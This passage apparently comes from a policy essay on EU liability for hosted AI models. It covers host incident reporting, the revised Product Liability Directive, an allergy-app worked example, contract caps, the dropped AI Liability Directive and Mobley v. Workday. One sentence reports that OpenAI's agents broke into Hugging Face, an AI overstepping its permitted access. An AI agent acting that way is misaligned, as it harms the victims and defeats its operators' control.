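Suppose a criminal steals the vendor's access key and uses the account to plan cyberattacks. With Opus 5 on Bedrock, the first sign might be an unusually large bill. With Fable 5, a reviewer at AWS might spot the prompts on Bedrock, and both Google and Anthropic could spot them on Google's platform. But Anthropic could report the incident on Bedrock only if AWS told it about the misuse. AWS does not explain in its data retention guide what it shares with a developer after finding misuse. Requiring hosts to report their findings, without the underlying prompts, would fill this gap with little loss of privacy.

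A host can withdraw a model quickly when asked. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw the model from all users because of a US export control order, and AWS did so. A host that found a dangerous fault on its own could also withdraw a model, but the AI Act does not clearly require it to.

The hardest case is a change in how the host runs the model. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* extends the shared responsibility model to incidents, so AWS handles those in the Bedrock service itself. But if AWS replaced an inference engine and the loan scores shifted, there would be no outage or intrusion to report. The vendor could look for such a shift by saving the model's answers to a fixed set of old applications and using Gao and colleagues' test to compare new answers with them every week. This comparison needs no reference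 weights, so it also works for closed models. In 2024 the researchers' most expensive audit cost less than a dollar.

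## Who pays when a hosted model causes harm

People hurt by an incident can seek compensation through liability law, which might apply to a host even where the AI Act gives it no role. In the EU the main change is the revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

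Under both directives, a victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The new directive states that software is a product, whether it runs on a device, is accessed through the cloud or is sold by subscription. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the 1985 text covered software. The new directive also treats the provider of an AI system under the AI Act as a manufacturer, so IONOS's claim to be the provider of its AI Model Hub could cost it more in court than under the AI Act.

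Member states must write the directive into national law before a victim can rely on it against a company. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, so Austrians may have to use the older rules for a while.

### Who can claim, and for what

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation. They can recover losses from death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, from damage to property, and from the destruction of data. They cannot claim for property they use only for work, or for data used for work. The 1985 directive's €500 threshold for property damage disappears.

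Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves trigger liability under this directive, so the rejected applicant in the loan example gets nothing from it, even if she can prove that the model was biased. The same limit applies to AI agents that spend money. A company that sells one under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains.

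The directive also excludes information. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company that sells a chatbot could argue that the chatbot's answers are information too. The argument is weaker for software that works out an answer for one user's situation, because the directive states that software can cause damage "through its execution".

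### What a host could be

The directive gives a host more possible roles than the AI Act does, and each has its own conditions.

| Possible role | When a host would fit | When it would have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | It trained the model, or presents the service as its own product | The product is defective |
| Maker of a component | Its running service is part of the vendor's product | The service is defective and made the vendor's product defective |
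| Importer | It is the first to sell a non-EU developer's model in the EU | The model is defective |
| Distributor | It sells a model that someone else has already put on the EU market | The victim cannot identify a liable company in the EU, and the host does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her asking |
| Online platform | Consumers buy from other traders through it | As for a distributor, and only if an average consumer would think the platform was the seller or controlled the seller |

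A sales channel fits naturally into the distributor role. Under the AI Act, a host can argue that it distributes models, not systems. That argument does not work under the directive, which covers software in general and defines a component to include any intangible item. But a distributor can easily avoid liability. AWS could do so by naming Anthropic's Irish company when a victim asks about Claude.

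The platform rule matters even less for Bedrock or Foundry, whose customers are mostly businesses. It matters more for the app store where a consumer finds the finished product.

A host faces a greater risk of liability under the component rule. A component can be a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. An app that calls a hosted model stops working when the host's service does, so that service seems to fit. A host could reply that the directive does not apply to services as such and expressly excludes internet access. But internet access is excluded because a manufacturer does not control it, whereas the vendor picks its host and builds the app around it. The list of those who must pay includes the manufacturer of a component, and it is not obvious that a company providing a service "manufactures" anything. However,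 the definition of an economic operator includes the provider of a related service, which suggests that lawmakers meant to cover it.

A host that sells another company's model in its own name, as AWS does with Alibaba's Qwen, could count as an importer. If the developer is outside the EU, the importer is liable alongside it. AWS could argue that it is only a distributor because Alibaba had already made Qwen available in Europe. The victim might then look for an authorised representative in the EU, since these representatives are also liable. The AI Act requires many non-EU developers to appoint one.

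A host can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a model. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. This test is quite different from the European Commission's one-third rule for computing power. A host that quantised a model so heavily that it began to misread medicine doses might meet the test while using almost no computing power. The host would still be exempt if it proved that the defect lay in a part of the model it had not affected.

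Open-weight models can shift liability towards the host. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes a model and a vendor builds it into a product, the vendor, not the university, is liable for the model's defects. If a host charges for access to the same model, it is supplying the model commercially, so the victim may be able to sue the host as well as the vendor.

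### A worked example: the allergy app

Suppose that in February 2027 a Belgian company launches an app that reads food labels for people with allergies. The app sends the text of each label to an American developer's model, which a host runs on its own machines. A woman with a milk allergy scans a packet of biscuits. The label lists casein, a milk protein, but the app tells her the biscuits are safe. She eats them and spends four days in hospital, and a court values her lost earnings and suffering at €40,000.

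She can sue the Belgian company as the app's manufacturer without knowing why the app failed, because a manufacturer is also liable for defective components it chose to build in. Whether she can sue the others depends on what caused the failure.

| What went wrong | App company | Developer | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not recognise casein as milk | Liable | Liable as maker of the component | Perhaps, if it counts as the importer |
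| The host's filter cut off the end of the label | Liable | Probably not | Liable, if its service counts as a component |
| The app asked the model only whether the label contained the word "milk" | Liable | Has a defence, because the fault is in the app's design | Has the same defence |

If more than one company is liable, she can recover the full €40,000 from any of them, which matters most when the app company is small and goes bankrupt. She does not have to work out each company's share, which the companies settle among themselves afterwards.

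The claimant needs evidence to find the cause of the harm. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive does not harmonise the rules on disclosure by companies she has not sued, so if only the host knows which filters were running, she has a reason to sue the host as well.

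A host that never stored the prompt or recorded its filter settings cannot disclose them. The directive partly compensates for this. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. She could show the court the label and a screenshot of the app's answer without having to explain how the model works, and the companies could then try to rebut the presumption.

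A company also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. AI companies will be tempted to use it because they often cannot predict what a model will do. It should fail in this case, because an ordinary test on common milk ingredients would have found the fault. A company can usually also argue that the defect appeared only after the sale, but not if the defect came from software or a related service still within the manufacturer's control.

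### How contracts move the bill

Article 15 forbids companies to use contracts to limit or exclude their liability to the injured woman. They can still use contracts to decide who ultimately bears the cost, but most of the protection that hosts offer customers covers a different kind of claim.

Since 2023 Amazon, Microsoft and Google have promised to defend business customers against some copyright claims over AI output and to pay the resulting damages. This kind of promise is called an indemnity. The table shows the pattern in their standard contracts up to 2025. They revise these terms often, and large customers negotiate their own.

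| Host | Copyright cover for its own products | Cover for other developers' models | Usual cap on the host's other liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Output of its own models, first Titan and later Nova | Mostly left to the developer; Anthropic offers its own cover for Claude | What the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months |
| Microsoft | Its Copilot assistants | OpenAI's models on Azure, if the customer keeps the required safeguards switched on | For subscriptions, what the customer paid for the product in the previous 12 months |
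| Google | Its own models, for both training data and output | Mostly left to the developer | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |

Microsoft's cover for OpenAI's models is the exception, and it shows that a host can protect customers who use a model it did not train if it has commercial reasons to. Otherwise, a customer's protection changes when it picks a different model from the same catalogue. None of these copyright promises would help the allergy app's maker, because the woman is not suing over copyright.

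If the app company pays €40,000 to a woman harmed by the model and the host's filter was at fault, the company can try to recover the money from the host. But if their contract caps the host's liability at 12 months of fees, and the company spent €1,000 a month on the hosted model, it could claim only €12,000 and would be €28,000 short. If the woman sued the host instead, she could collect all €40,000, since the cap does not bind her. The host might then try to recover that money from the app company. AWS's standard agreement, for example, makes customers cover claims that arise from their use of the service.

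National law governs these claims between companies, so it determines whether such clauses would hold up. The directive expressly allows small software makers to agree with manufacturers using their components that those manufacturers will not seek repayment. A vendor could argue that lawmakers would not have written this rule for small firms if hyperscalers could get the same result through their standard terms. The counterargument is that the rule only guarantees the waiver for small firms and does not affect other companies' contracts. Until courts decide, a small vendor would be wise to buy insurance.

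### The liability law that the EU dropped

The Commission had planned a second law for harms that the product rules leave out, such as discrimination. In September 2022 it proposed the AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. According to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the proposal, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. They would also have presumed that a fault had caused the damage unless the defendant rebutted the presumption.

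The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its AI liability proposal, and completed the withdrawal that October. In December the Parliament's legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly against suing over it. In *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, Bertuzzi (2025) expected that vote to end the proposal for good. Claims based on fault now depend on each country's own law (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The rejected loan applicant can still sue under national discrimination law or seek compensation under the GDPR, but no EU-wide presumption helps her prove what the software did.

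The idea of new liability rules returned in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the summer. In a debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members of the Parliament asked for such rules, and the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Commission defended itself on more practical grounds, saying that national governments had been reluctant, that nobody expected an agreement soon, and that the AI Act and the new product rules already dealt with some of the same problems.

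*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, points out that its fines can punish a company without compensating a victim. He is right, and the break-in exposes a further gap. Hugging Face could not claim under the product rules because it is a company, and a model that its developer is still testing may not be on the market. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that covers testing and development.

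Reviving the 2022 text would do less for people harmed through a hosted model. Its presumption applied mainly where the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage. The AI Act gives hosts few such duties, so a victim often could not have pointed to a breach by the host. A 2025 study for the Parliament found neither directive sufficient and therefore recommended strict liability, meaning liability without fault, for high-risk systems (summarised in Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*). That would help the loan applicant claim against whoever operates or supplies the scoring software, but it would cover the host only if the law named hosts.

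### Mobley v. Workday

An American case shows how a court can apply existing law to a software vendor as well as its customers. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to handle job applications, in a federal court in California. He alleges that its AI screening tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. US employment discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday had not been his prospective employer.

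The court rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let the case continue on the theory that it was the employers' agent. An employer's agent can count as an employer under the federal laws in question. The court found it plausible that customers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The ruling concerned only whether the claims could proceed, and no court has found that Workday discriminated.

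In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim against Workday as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this a low bar. More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

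On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions. It says two companies built the three disputed features, and each employer switches them on and configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined.

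It also argues that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence in either direction, because most applicants for any job are rejected or hear nothing. The relevant evidence would be how the rejection rates of different groups compared. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

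If the agent theory survives, it will threaten vendors far more than hosts. Workday is in the same position as the vendor of the scoring software in the loan example. An employer that uses software like Workday's may have delegated part of its hiring to the vendor, but it has delegated nothing to the cloud company whose model summarised the CVs. The theory would better fit a host that sold a finished AI hiring agent that rejected candidates itself. Cloud companies already sell AI agents, so a plaintiff may eventually test the theory against one of them.
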